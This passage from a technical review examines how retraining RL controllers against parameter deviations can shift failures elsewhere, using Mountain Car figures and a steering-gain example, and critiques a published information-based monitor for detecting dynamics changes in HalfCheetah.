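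In Mountain Car, unprotected repair created new failures. It fixed 189 of the 523 failing regions, which would have left 334, but 363 were failing afterwards. So 29 regions had started to fail, and at least 18 of them had previously been proven safe, because only 11 regions had been neither proven safe nor found to fail. Protected repair would have left 400 failing regions if it had caused no new failures, but it left 410. All the proven regions still passed, so the ten new failures must be among the 11 unproven regions, which the method does not protect.

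Unprotected repair still left fewer failing regions overall in Mountain Car. An engineer might accept that for a prototype, but probably not for a machine already in use, because its operators rely on the behaviour they know.

To repair a controller for parameter changes, an engineer could divide the range of deviations into blocks and protect those around δ₀. Each sample would combine a deviation with a starting state. The verification program needs a model of the dynamics, so only the sampled checks would be possible with a black-box simulator. With 141 protected blocks and 100 starts in each, these checks require 14,100 simulation runs for every change of weights. A hundred changes require 1.4 million runs, compared with 10,000 for one of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer searches.

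### Whether a fix moves the failure elsewhere

A repair can remove the violation that the engineer found and widen the tolerated range, but still bring the nearest violation closer. Suppose a controller steers a car in proportion to its sideways position y, with strength k, and the car multiplies that steering by g. The next position is then (1 − gk)y. If the car's distance from the centre must at least halve at every step, gk must be between 0.5 and 1.5.

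The multiplier g is nominally 1, and the original controller has k = 1.2. A search finds a violation at g = 1.3. Reducing k to 0.8 or 0.6 fixes this violation, but the two values have different effects on the rest of the range.

| Controller | Tolerated multipliers | Distance from nominal to the nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original, k = 1.2 | 0.42 to 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Retrained, k = 0.8 | 0.63 to 1.88 | 0.38 |
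| Retrained, k = 0.6 | 0.83 to 2.50 | 0.17 |

With k = 0.6, the tolerated range is twice as wide as before, but a 17 per cent loss of steering now reaches its edge. An engineer who retested only at 1.3 would consider this controller repaired.

A proper test would therefore measure the minimum violating distance before and after retraining, using fresh searches over the same range with the same simulation budget. Each controller would need about 20 searches, as in a comparison of two search methods. Retraining results vary by chance, so the engineer should repeat the retraining several times. Another set of controllers should get the same amount of extra training on evenly randomised parameters, because any improvement might otherwise come from the extra training itself.

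The distance could also rise because the remaining violations have become harder to find. To check this, the engineer could test random deviations closer to δ₀ than the original nearest violation and compare the share that fail before and after.

None of the retraining and repair studies above reports such a test. The closest evidence comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, 2020), a study of simulated robots. Controllers trained against a single learned adversary did not consistently tolerate changed dynamics, and new adversaries could still easily make them fail. This suggests that the controllers had learned to resist only that adversary's attacks. Training against adversaries picked at random from a population made the controllers more robust, but only about as robust as domain randomisation did. An engineer should therefore have evidence that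 retraining on violating deviations works better than evenly randomised training before running the searches.

### Watching for a deviation in operation

If retraining fails or costs too much, an engineer can try to detect a dangerous parameter deviation before it causes harm. Machines usually have no sensors for friction or steering gain, so a monitor has to estimate such parameters from the machine's motion or detect their effects.

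Estimating a steering multiplier can be simple. Suppose the controller gives steering commands u of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and the measured wheel angles r are 0.12, −0.05 and 0.16. The best-fitting multiplier is Σur / Σu² = 0.077 / 0.14 = 0.55, which is 10 per cent above a nominal value of 0.5. If the search found a violation at 0.60, the alarm should sound well before the estimate reaches 0.60, because the estimate has some error and the search may have missed violations closer to the nominal value.

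A monitor can estimate a parameter only when that parameter affects the motion. For example, it can learn almost nothing about a car's steering multiplier while the car is driving straight ahead. In Cart-Pole, a monitor may only be able to estimate the ratio of the push to the cart's mass, but that may be enough to judge the danger.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, tried to detect changes without estimating any parameter. Their monitor measures how well the current state S and action A predict the next state S′:

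P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

The entropy H measures uncertainty, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. If the three entropies are 2, 1 and 2 bits and the mutual information is 1.5 bits, P is 1.5 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.3. The monitor also tracks the uncertainty that remains about S′ when S and A are known, the uncertainty that remains about S and A when S′ is known, and the difference between the two. It raises an alarm when P or any of these three numbers moves more than three standard deviations from its normal average.

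Hafez and colleagues tested the monitor on 21 trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. After 14 normal episodes, they introduced one of eight changes: 10 per cent more gravity, an external force (two strengths), noise in the actions (three levels) or noise in the sensor readings (two levels). The monitor detected 89.3 per cent of the changes, compared with 44.0 per cent when the same rule was applied to the reward. The median delay was 42 measurement windows, or about 2,100 simulation steps, for the monitor and 184 windows for the reward.

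These rates are hard to interpret because Hafez and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not run a false-alarm test. After each change, the monitor had about 36,000 steps in which to raise an alarm, equivalent to 120 separate windows. If the measurements were normally distributed and independent between windows, a single number would cross its limits by chance in 28 per cent of trials with no change. If the monitor's four numbers were also independent of each other, at least one would do so in 73 per cent of trials. The four are related, so the true rate is probably lower, but it could still account for many of the detections. Running the monitor for another 36 normal episodes would settle this.

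The test also provides little evidence about fixed parameters. Of the eight changes, only gravity is clearly a fixed parameter, and it accounts for 21 of the 168 trials. The monitor missed 18 trials, and the published rates do not show how many of these involved gravity. The method may struggle to detect a change in gravity or steering gain if the machine's motion stays just as predictable. Even when the alarm sounds, the engineer doesn't know whether the machine is near a violating deviation, because the monitor gives no parameter values to compare with the search results.
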